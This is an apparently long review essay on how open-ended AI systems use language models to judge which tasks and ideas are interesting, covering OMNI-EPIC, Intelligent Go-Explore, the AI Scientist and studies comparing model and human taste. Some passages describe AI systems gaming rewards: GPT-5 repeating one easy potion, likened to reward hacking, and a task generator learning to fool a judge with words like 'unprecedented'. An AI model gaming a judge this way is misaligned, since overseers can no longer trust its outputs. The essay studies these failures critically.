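The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, which starts with a few written descriptions. It picks an archived task at random, finds the most similar ones, and prompts a language model to propose a new task that is learnable and interesting. Another prompt turns the description into code that sets up the world, moves its objects, rewards the agent and determines when an attempt ends. If the code does not run, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which has up to five tries to fix it.

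A model of interestingness then compares the task with the most similar tasks in the archive. This check should catch tasks that repeat ones left out of the first prompt, which can't include the whole archive. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the skills of an earlier robot that solved a similar task. If the robot fails, the language model can revise the task's code, for example by simplifying the world. If the robot still can't learn the task, it enters the archive as a failure so that later prompts can avoid similar difficulties.

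For example, one robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps, and another to cross a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross it. In the same run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only 1 as uninteresting, so it made little difference in that run. The count of learned tasks is uncertain, because the program's decisions about success matched those of 50 human participants only 72.7% of the time.

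Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive. The other still prompted a language model for learnable tasks, but not for interesting ones, and had no second check. This second version is much like the baseline missing from the kitchen experiment.

They measured variety by placing each task on a two-dimensional map, based on its description and code, and counting the grid squares that contained at least one task. The full system filled more squares than either cut-down version. In this comparison, the program skipped training and assumed that every task would succeed. Faldor and colleagues report a p-value below 0.05 but ran each version only three times. With so few runs, an exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.1 if each run counts once. The difference in variety is therefore less certain than they report.

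The other measure counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solved, and that a foundation model classified as interesting given the archive. The full system again scored higher, over five runs with real training. But the system had already used a language model to propose interesting tasks and discarded those that failed a similar test, so a high score on this measure is hardly surprising. Ratings from people who did not know which version had produced each task would be stronger evidence.

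Faldor and colleagues trained a separate robot for each task and did not test whether its skills carried over to other tasks. Their results support the claim that asking a language model for interesting tasks produces more varied ones, but they don't establish that an agent learns more useful things from those tasks.

### Choosing where to explore

A language model can also judge situations within a single task. Go-Explore is an older method that keeps an archive of situations an agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there with random actions. Its designers had to write rules for what counts as promising or new. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, Go-Explore could archive a situation if the agent had reached a new place or held more keys. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaced these rules with GPT-4. The model chooses which situation to return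 to and what to do there, and decides whether each new situation is interesting enough to keep.

They compared it with random actions and several other language model agents on puzzles and text games, giving each the same number of steps. In Coin Collector, where the player searches a maze of rooms for a coin, it was the only method that succeeded.

They also replaced GPT-4's decisions one at a time. In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. In the BabyAI task, the agent has to put one object next to another, and the third game involves finding ingredients and cooking a meal. The table gives the percentage of games solved:

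| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of situation to return to | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Every situation kept in the archive | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three replacements | 61 | 4 | 0 |
| No record of actions already tried | 33 | 72 | 72 |
| Original Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of actions mattered most in the two longer games, where removing it lowered success by 60 points in BabyAI and 92 in the cooking game. Removing its decision about what to keep, which is closest to a judgement of interest, lowered success by 20 and 28 points. This smaller effect is less certain, because the figures come from 25 runs and have margins of error of up to 20 points. In the Game of 24, a simple record of earlier attempts mattered more than any single decision by GPT-4. Much of the method's success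 therefore comes from choosing actions well and keeping a record of earlier attempts.

Lu and colleagues allowed at most 250 steps in BabyAI when they compared their method with the original Go-Explore, which they note has usually taken millions or even billions. The comparison is better evidence of how quickly GPT-4 can solve these games than of which method would eventually explore further.

All these games also have a goal set from outside. GPT-4 is prompted to keep new situations that are relevant to the task or could lead to others. "Interesting" here mostly means "likely to help solve this puzzle", which is easier to judge than whether a puzzle is worth solving.

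### Research programs that rate their own ideas

Automated research requires a judgement about which problems are worth solving. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a program that uses language models to propose machine-learning studies, run them and write them up. Jeff Clune co-authored this paper and also OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and *Intelligent Go-Explore*. Most of the evidence for using language models to judge interest in this way therefore comes from overlapping teams, though Du and colleagues' study is an exception.

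One version of the AI Scientist starts from a working program that people supply. A language model proposes variations on ideas in a growing archive. Each variation comes with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The model also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches the scientific literature in up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. It then selects a promising idea and runs up to five experiments.

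The literature search provides some outside check on novelty, as does trying to run the experiments on feasibility. The interestingness score has no comparable check at this stage. Experiments can run perfectly even when they test a dull idea that the model scored 9 out of 10.

The AI Scientist's best-known result provides little evidence about these scores. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. They gave one paper 6, 7 and 6, probably enough for acceptance at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The other two papers' scores were too low. Lu and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as planned, and judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

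These papers came from another version of the system, which writes its own starting code and develops ideas as short research proposals. People also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three for their fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. The result shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it can identify one using its own ratings. Lu and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among its common failures.

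They did test a language model's judgement of finished papers. Their automated reviewer tries to predict whether a conference accepted a paper. On papers from 2025, which postdate the model's training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%. Human reviewers had the same balanced accuracy in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. A program that used it to select papers would let through many weak ones.

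Judging an idea in advance is also a different problem, because the results are not yet known. To test the AI Scientist's ratings, researchers would have to record them before the experiments and then try ideas with low scores as well as high ones. If a program pursues only ideas it rates 8 or above, nobody finds out what the ideas rated 3 would have produced. Reviewers who did not know the scores could then judge the results. Even conference acceptance would be an imperfect measure of interest, since a careful study of a dull question can pass review.

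Such errors would matter more in a system that runs for a long time. In the University of British Columbia news release *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune hopes that communities of these agents could make discoveries endlessly by building on their earlier ones. If the system wrongly rated an idea as dull, it would lose that idea and every later discovery that depended on it.

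## How well do curiosity formulas and language models match human interest?

Researchers can find such errors by comparing a program's measure of interest with people's reactions, and they have done so for both curiosity formulas and language models. Some asked volunteers to rate how interesting they found something. Others gave volunteers no goal and recorded what they explored or chose to learn. A curiosity formula can match people badly and still help an agent, because a program and a person have different things left to learn. But a language model that is supposed to supply human taste fails when it disagrees with people.

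### Rating physical scenes

Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, asked 1,800 people to watch short simulated videos of objects rolling, colliding, falling or knocking over dominoes, and to rate how interesting each video was from 1 to 5. When the researchers split the ratings at random into two halves, the averages from the two halves had a correlation of 0.935, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People's average ratings were therefore very consistent, and 0.935 is roughly the highest correlation any formula could achieve with them.

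To calculate curiosity rewards, Martinez and colleagues trained a neural network on other videos to predict how objects would move. The network received the exact position and speed of every object instead of images. For each rated video, they computed the network's prediction error, the disagreement among three such networks, learning progress, and the reward from random network distillation. They also tried simple features that involve no prediction, such as the number of collisions.

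Prediction error was the best single measure, with a correlation of 0.360, or about 39% of the ceiling. That makes it a weak guide for choosing individual videos. People would typically rate a video only about 0.7 standard deviations above average if its prediction error was two standard deviations above average. None of the videos resembled a television showing static, so the study could not test the case in which prediction error is known to mislead an agent.

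Learning progress, which Martinez and colleagues measured as the drop in the network's error over the last 50,000 training steps, did worse, and its correlation with human ratings switched between positive and negative as training went on. This is weak evidence about whether people enjoy learning progress, because the formula measures the network's progress rather than the viewer's. An adult who has watched things fall for decades will learn something different from a video than a half-trained network does. This problem may affect prediction error less, since a scene with many interacting objects is hard for both people and networks to predict.

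People also seem to like things that have little to do with learning. Of all the features that the researchers combined with prediction error, the number of collisions improved the match most. *Measuring and predicting variation in the interestingness of physical structures* found that adults rated taller and more precarious block towers as more interesting. Simple features can even match people's ratings better overall than prediction error does. When Martinez and colleagues fitted a combination of all their scene features to the ratings, the correlation was 0.51. But the correlation was small and negative for falling objects and draped cloth, so the combination did not capture what makes physical scenes interesting in general.

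### Exploring without a goal

Ratings show what people like to watch, which may differ from what they do. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, the simplified *Minecraft* from the OMNI experiments, for up to 20 minutes. They explained the controls but gave the players no goal and showed no score. They then measured how much of the game each player had discovered, mainly by counting milestones such as making a tool, and compared this with three quantities that researchers use as intrinsic rewards.

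The first was the entropy of the situations a player had been in:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of recorded time the player spent in situation s. A player who spends equal time in eight situations has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one who stays in a single situation has an entropy of zero.

The second was empowerment, which measures how much influence a player's actions have on what happens next. It is the maximum mutual information between the action and the next situation, over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if four buttons lead to four different results, and zero if no button does anything. A player carrying wood and stone usually has more empowerment than one with nothing, because more buttons have an effect.

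The third was information gain, which Lidayan and colleagues estimated from counts. Taking an action N times in the same situation gives a total of log(1 + N), so the first attempt adds about 0.69 and the hundredth about 0.01. This estimate is closer to a visit count than to the change in beliefs that information gain usually refers to.

Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment reached more milestones. Information gain was not consistently related to the number of milestones reached. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can score highly on information gain by trying every button in every situation, even though most presses have no effect.

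This is weaker evidence about motivation than it may seem. The study's description of a situation included what the player was carrying, so making a new tool counted as entering a new situation and raised the entropy. Skilled players would therefore score highly on entropy whether or not they wanted variety. The study also measured progress in a game and did not ask anyone what they found interesting.

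The changes over time are more informative. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding an agent for variety early on and for control later. An earlier study they cite provides separate evidence for control. Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) found that people playing *Little Alchemy*, a game about combining elements, preferred combinations that opened up more possibilities later.

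Lidayan and colleagues trained two agents, rewarding one for entropy and the other for reaching unfamiliar situations. Adults did better than both on every exploration score, and the agents needed over 100 times as many interactions to reach similar performance. An agent with a hand-written reward for milestones matched adults on the average number of milestones per game. Part of the human advantage must come from experience, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played *Minecraft*.

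Children often talked to themselves while playing, and those who stated goals more often, such as needing to find meat, reached more milestones per game. The correlation was 0.8, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of only ten children.

### Do people follow learning progress?

In several experiments, people have chosen freely among tasks. Desvaux and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Alexandr Ten and colleagues, people used information about their own competence to avoid easy tasks. When Ten and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices, models that included learning progress fitted best. This supports the idea behind learning-progress curricula, although it doesn't show that learning progress was people's only motive.

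Curiosity about facts follows a related pattern. A 2009 study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, which Desvaux and colleagues also describe, found that people were least curious about a question when they had no idea of the answer or were overly confident that they knew it. Learning progress could explain this, because people have little to gain at either extreme, but so could a simple preference for medium difficulty. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a task at which people succeed about half the time but cannot improve, since only a preference for medium difficulty would keep them working on it.

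In 2024, Gaia Molinaro and colleagues published *Latent learning progress drives autonomous goal selection in human reinforcement learning*, a study of how people choose goals. Latent learning progress, a different version of the idea, is progress that success rates do not yet show. Suppose a recipe uses two of four ingredients in a particular order, which allows 12 possibilities, and a player has ruled out six by trying them. Every attempt has failed, so the learning-progress formula in Kanitscheider and colleagues' *Minecraft* curriculum would give zero. But the player knows that half the possibilities are gone, which is a good reason to continue.

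### Choosing among six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used the 2024 experiment to test language models. In the original, 175 people played an alchemy game with six potions. On each turn, a player picked a potion to make, then chose two or four ingredients in order. The game showed only whether the flask filled. Some recipes used other potions as ingredients, so solving one could help with another.

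Players first had 12 practice turns with assigned potions, then made 144 attempts at potions of their own choosing. The researchers then tested them by having them make each of the six potions four times, along with two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. The researchers had not announced the test and paid nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn all six was largely self-motivated.

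Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models. Every prompt contained the full record of earlier attempts, so the models could learn in context. Four were general-purpose models from 2025. The fifth, Centaur, is a language model that its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour. These are the averages:

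| Player | Correct while learning | Correct at test | Picked the same potion again | Variety of potions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

The test column covers the six original potions. Variety is the entropy of the choices. A player who chose all six equally often would have a variety of ln 6, or about 1.79.

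GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people in the learning phase and much worse at test, because they usually found one recipe and kept making that potion. A player who knows one of the six recipes would score 1/6, or 0.17, at test, which is the median score for both models. In a typical GPT-5 run, nearly every attempt in the learning phase succeeded, so the model had found its recipe during practice or almost immediately afterwards.

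Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking. Human players spread their attempts across the potions and often rehearsed the recipes in cycles, even though nobody had promised them anything for learning more than one. This weakens the objection that the models reasonably treated a full flask as success because their instructions never asked them to learn every recipe. A curriculum based on learning progress would also have dropped a potion that the agent always got right, so the formula is closer to people on this point than GPT-5 is.

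Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choices, and in all 50 runs it chose the first potion on the list most often. In a typical run, it never made the potions it chose. Centaur switched potions more often than people did but learned little, despite its training on human behaviour.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people. It chose easy potions and repeated its choices about as often as they did, and it also tended to cycle through the potions. But it learned far more consistently than people. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.32 among people and 0.03 among Gemini's runs, so 50 runs of Gemini do not resemble 50 different people. People also often worked through possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, about 13 times per player on average, while no model averaged more than 4.

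Molinaro and colleagues compared human and model players on all their measures together. On average, each model's runs were further from the most similar person than people were from each other.

### Other prompts, games and models

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so Molinaro and colleagues also prompted three of the models to think step by step, in up to 100 words, before each choice. GPT-5's success while learning rose to 0.99, but it still picked the same potion again 98% of the time and scored only 0.32 at test. Qwen3 repeated its choice less often, 69% of the time, and its test score rose to 0.38. Gemini scored perfectly at test but now switched potions more often than people did. Reasoning therefore improved the models' potion-making, but their choices did not become much more like people's.

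Describing the model as a university student taking part in a study for course credit changed GPT-5's results even less. It scored 0.88 while learning and 0.23 at test. The same prompt made Gemini cycle through the potions about ten times per run, compared with twice for people, so Gemini may have exaggerated a human habit instead of reproducing it.

GPT-5 behaved the same way when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words. Claude's score while learning rose from 0.07 to 0.45 with the acrobatic moves, which suggests that its low score in the original game was partly due to the potion story.

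In a second game, players filled nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and lost a net's contents if they switched to another animal. People tend to stay with an animal after switching has become the better choice. Gemini and Qwen3 did this about as much as people, GPT-5 did it more, and Claude switched at all in only 10 of 40 runs. Gemini also matched people on the other two measures, but the human data were public, and Molinaro and colleagues cannot rule out that Gemini was trained on them. Players are given the goal of filling as many nets as possible, so the game tests commitment to a plan more than interest.

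GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, played the same version of the potion game as people, using a web browser. It scored 0.27 while learning and 0.18 at test, and often repeated choices that had failed. Because both the model and the interface had changed, the result does not show whether GPT-5.4 chooses goals better or worse than GPT-5. Molinaro and colleagues say that newer models or models from other companies may behave differently. Gemini's results show how much models of about the same age can differ.

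### Rating mathematics problems

Language models do better when they only have to give ratings. For *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics to rate 18 competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. They also had 12 language models rate the same problems, asking each model 20 times.

The language models' average ratings agreed well with people's. R², the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other can account for, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. Between random halves of the human group, R² was 0.72. The best models, from the French company Mistral, predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would.

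These figures are uncertain because they are based on only 18 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the human comparison runs from 0.53 to 0.87. The set included a deliberately dull problem, "What is 28 + 13?", and a rater can improve the correlation just by recognising a few cases like this that are easy to judge.

The models did much worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model asked three times answers 50 each time. Both averages are 50, but to match the people's ratings, one of the model's ratings has to move down by 30 and another up by 30, an average of 20 points across the three ratings. This average is called the Wasserstein distance. Between two halves of the human group, it averaged 9.5 points. For most models it was between 15 and 22, with GPT-5 at 21.2.

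The small model Mistral 7B came closest, with a distance of 12.4, but this rose to 19.0 at a lower temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. Some of its apparent resemblance to a varied group of people may therefore come from randomness, which can produce the right spread of answers without reflecting the different tastes that make people disagree.

Combining the answers of several models worked better. Mishra and colleagues found four models whose pooled ratings differed from people's by 9.07 points, about as much as two groups of people differed from each other. Groups of models chosen using some of the problems did almost as well on the rest. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family give similar answers.

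The models also differed from people in their reasons for finding problems interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important qualities such as a simple and elegant problem statement were. For each quality, the contestants' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". When asked 50 times, most models gave only one or two different answers. This partly reflects the same lack of spread, since asking one model 50 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 50 people.

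A clearer difference is that the models' interest ratings were more closely related to their difficulty ratings than people's were. R² between the two ratings was 0.47 for the average person, above 0.8 for most models, and about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. Part of this gap may come from averaging each model's answers, which removes random variation that remains in one person's ratings. But if the models largely treat hard problems as interesting, they could agree with people on this set of problems and still misjudge how interesting people would find a long, tedious one.

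### Why a good average is not enough

A program that chooses puzzles by average rating can reject the ones some people like most, even if it predicts the averages perfectly. Suppose 100 people rate two puzzles. Everyone gives the first 60, while ten people give the second 100 and the other ninety give it 40, for an average of 46. The program will always choose the first puzzle, although ten people much prefer the second. On Picbreeder, such a program would have discarded many pictures that survived because a single visitor liked them.

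Agreement with people about human-written problems may also not extend to machine-written work, which an open-ended system has to judge. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and showed some of the rest to 30 new participants, who did not know that a machine had written them. The participants found many of the problems interesting, and each model's problems had an average rating of about 60 out of 100. But even the best language-model judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with the participants' ratings, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

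Some drop was likely, because the models had written all the problems to be interesting, and items of similar quality are harder to rank. Open-ended systems face the same difficulty, since their searches eliminate most obviously bad candidates early. Models whose judgments matched people's on human-written problems were no better than others at judging machine-written ones, so performance on human-written problems is a poor way to choose a model to judge machine-written ones.

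### Choosing for oneself and judging for others

A rating also leaves out the rater's history. Someone who has just learned to make the green potion may find it less interesting than they did a minute earlier, although the potion hasn't changed. A model could therefore predict people's ratings of all six potions perfectly and still spend 144 turns making the same one. To choose a series of goals, a learner also has to keep track of what it knows, notice when it has nothing left to gain, and decide when to give up.

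The potion experiment does not directly refute OMNI. Molinaro and colleagues asked each model only which potion it would like to make, without OMNI's reminder that the aim is to learn as many skills as possible. GPT-5 might explore all six potions if told to, or correctly predict that a person would tire of the first. A direct test would show the model a real player's record up to some turn and ask it to predict that player's next choice. The prompt about the university student comes closest, but it describes a typical participant rather than a specific one.

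Another study shows that people can like a model's ideas even when those ideas differ from what people come up with. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 176 people to imagine a room containing a given set of objects and invent tasks to pass the time. They gave the same assignment to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, along with each person's scores on questionnaires about values and thinking style. Another 75 people then rated the tasks without knowing where they came from.

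The raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and slightly more fun than the tasks people invented, but the kinds of activity differed. About 74% of GPT-4o's tasks involved mental or artistic activities such as music and writing. Only 5% involved relaxation or housework, compared with 32% of the human tasks. When the list of objects included another person, 58% of the human tasks were for more than one player, such as a pillow fight, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's. People whose questionnaire scores showed that they valued openness to change invented tasks that raters found more novel and more fun, but GPT-4o did not reproduce this pattern when it received the same scores.

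The comparison is slightly uneven because the raters saw every valid task people invented but only the first one GPT-4o produced for each profile. The result also depends on people's aim, which was to pass the time. An afternoon nap does that well even if raters wouldn't consider it novel. Training a system to produce ideas that raters enjoy could therefore move it further from the goals people choose for themselves.

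## Does tying a system to human taste limit what it can discover?

Even a judge that matched human taste perfectly might hold a system back, because people sometimes dismiss ideas that later turn out to matter. A system trained to score well with an imperfect judge may also exploit the judge's mistakes, and a language model used as the judge may have narrower preferences than the people it is supposed to represent. But a system that ignored human taste could produce endless results that nobody can use, understand or control.

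### Ideas that look dull or absurd

An unprecedented discovery resembles little in a language model's training text, or resembles ideas that people have already dismissed. The model may therefore give it a low rating, and the system will not pursue it. In OMNI, a low rating would cut a task's weight to a thousandth.

A judge can be very accurate and still reject every important idea. Suppose 10,000 proposals look absurd, but ten of them would lead to something important. A judge that rejects all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, even though it misses the ten important ones.

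Some discoveries looked absurd at first, and others looked dull. When Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, most geologists disagreed, and many weren't persuaded until evidence from the sea floor emerged in the 1960s. But they argued about the idea at length, so a judge of interest might have accepted it even if a judge of truth would not. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas is a harder case, because few biologists paid it any attention until 1900. A judge with the typical taste of 1866 would probably have rated it no higher than other reports on plant breeding.

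Researchers could test whether a language model would recognize the value of Mendel's paper by training it only on text from before 1866 and having it rank the paper among others from the period. A current model would be unsuitable because its training text includes modern biology textbooks. Researchers would also need to include papers that deserved to be forgotten, because a judge that rated every obscure paper highly would be useless.

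The board game Go is a cleaner example. Hughes and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals, played moves that human experts would have been very unlikely to choose. A program that discarded moves because professionals found them odd would have lost some of its best ones. AlphaGo could keep them because the rules of Go determine who wins. People later improved their own results against it by studying how it played. The choice of game reflected human taste, but the individual moves did not need human approval. Most open-ended systems have no comparable rule for success, so their designers cannot separate the choice of task from the judgement of each result as easily.

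Zhang and colleagues reply that people often sense that something will be useful before they know what for. Children learn skills through play without intending to, and scientists explore new areas whose benefits appear only later. The argument comes from a 2015 book by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who also co-wrote the OMNI paper. If it is right, people judge ideas partly by how promising they seem as well as by what has succeeded before, and a model that learned to do the same could favour unfamiliar ideas.

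Mendel's case partly supports the reply. He spent eight years on his peas, so at least one person found them interesting. But a model that reproduced the typical opinion of his time would have missed what he saw. The reply therefore better supports letting individuals follow their hunches, as Picbreeder did, than having one judge for everyone. The evidence for it is also selective, because people forget the scientists whose hunches led nowhere.

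One simple protection is to reserve some training for tasks that the judge rejects. In the earlier example with 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks, OMNI chooses each boring task about once in 15,000 choices. Reserving 10% of choices for the boring tasks would raise this to once in 900. This would help much less with an endless list, because with a million rejected tasks, each would be chosen only once in ten million choices.

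### Training a generator to please the judge

OMNI's experiments barely test whether a system could exploit the judge's errors, because the language model that proposes or filters tasks does not learn from the judge's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues expect problems if someone trains a task generator to produce tasks that the judge scores as interesting. By Goodhart's law, the generator might eventually produce tasks that score well without being interesting.

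Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 tasks, of which ten are interesting. A judge accepts all ten but also wrongly accepts 1% of the dull ones, or about ten more. Half the accepted tasks are then interesting, up from 1% of those proposed. But a generator rewarded for acceptance gets the same reward for a dull task as for an interesting one. If the judge accepts any dull task whose description includes the word "unprecedented", the generator can learn to add that word every time, and the judge will then accept every task even though almost none are interesting.

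Bradley and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which their language model's grades became less reliable for the highest-scoring stories. Their program only searched for texts with high grades and didn't train the generator. A generator trained on those grades could repeat a trick that earned high grades in every new task.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. It starts with a language model that has already learned about human interests from text. People then evaluate the model's judgements, and developers use these evaluations to train it further, as often as necessary. The method is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers used in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People can recognise a good backflip even though it is hard to write a formula for one.

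The evaluations have to include the generator's latest output. In the example, only about one in a hundred of the original tasks exploits the judge's mistake, so a sample of 100 might not reveal it. Once the generator has learned to exploit the mistake, almost any sample will reveal it. People can then mark these tasks as dull, and the judge can learn to ignore the word.

Zhang and colleagues leave this method for future work. Ding and colleagues retrained their model on new comparisons during a search, but the comparisons were simulated and concerned similarity rather than interest. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a judge can keep up with a generator that learns to exploit it.

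New feedback can correct a judge that gives high ratings to things people find dull, but it cannot correct a weakness that people share, such as a preference for impressive descriptions. To reduce conservatism, people would also need to evaluate some of the tasks the judge rejected, because a neglected idea like Mendel's would be among them. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that an open-ended system should bring unexpected and possibly important results to its users' attention.

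### How similar are language models' answers?

A system could also run out of variety because its language model keeps returning to the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this with 100 real user requests that had no single right answer, such as one for a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 responses per request from each model, and their main analysis covers 25 models. They measured how alike two responses were by cosine similarity, which is at most 1.

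When a model responded to the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba produced exactly the same motto. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

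These similarity scores make the responses look more alike than they are, because two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe this as a reference for the scale rather than a proper baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated a better baseline from the original responses of 43 models. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase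 variety. The models' answers are more alike than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The average is closer to 1 than to 22, but neither figure is an estimate of what the count would be for 25 different people.

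The river is the dominant metaphor in language models' responses about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and used a language model to label the comparisons. About 81% of the responses included a river, 18% a sculptor, 16% a pickpocket and 14% a weaver, with some responses offering several metaphors. In responses from the original 43 models, 90% included a river and only 3% anything to do with weaving. But responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tested.

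People have also likened time to a river since antiquity, but neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also tested whether different instructions would help. One prompt described the model as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas, which would be 4 if four ideas were equally common, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Better prompts can therefore make one idea less dominant without necessarily producing many new ones.

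These results concern what models write, whereas a model of interestingness has to judge ideas. Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people judging each item. Automatic judges agreed less with the average human rating when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were of similar quality. Some of this drop in agreement is expected, as with the machine-written mathematics problems, and it does not show that automatic judges all prefer the same ideas.

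### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

Small tendencies towards the familiar can accumulate when models repeatedly work from each other's output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a text and another describe the picture. Each description became the text for the next picture, for 100 rounds.

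Hintze and colleagues started with 100 texts that a novelty search had made as different as possible, and ran each at seven levels of randomness. One text described a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace. The pictures changed from a politician to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious room with no trace of politics. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. They call these results "visual elevator music".

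The researchers sorted the final descriptions from all 700 runs into 12 groups and found similar scenes at every level of randomness. Their sorting method produces however many groups they choose, and they chose 12 because adding more improved the fit only slightly. Some groups were also broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The experiment shows that very different starting points often led to the same kinds of scene, but it doesn't show that the models can draw only 12 kinds of picture.

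Hintze and colleagues saw the same drift with all 16 combinations of four drawing models and four describing models, using 40 starting texts for each. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to the next, and the choice of drawing model for 0.2%. In a Scimex press release about the study, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, Hintze attributes much of the drift to the training pictures, which reflect what people tend to photograph. In some runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures suddenly switched to another generic scene after several hundred rounds.

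A similar loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) settled even faster, with the similarity between consecutive pictures generally above 0.75 from the second round on. This shows that individual runs settle, but not that different runs end with the same scenes.

People drift too when they pass information along. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chain tended to end with a straight line sloping upwards. Each participant replaces lost details with what they expect, as in a game of telephone.

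Neither picture loop directly tests the use of human taste to guide a search, because the models only describe and redraw the pictures they receive, and nothing selects the interesting ones. On Picbreeder, by contrast, a visitor could keep a picture because it was unusual.

### Archives and several judges

An archive can stop a system from being rewarded repeatedly for the same idea. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' labels, the 750 metaphors about time contain 37 different comparisons. An archive with one place for each would hold 37 metaphors, and only one of them would compare time to a river. But an archive can preserve rare ideas only if the generator produces them, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in responses that offered a list of metaphors.

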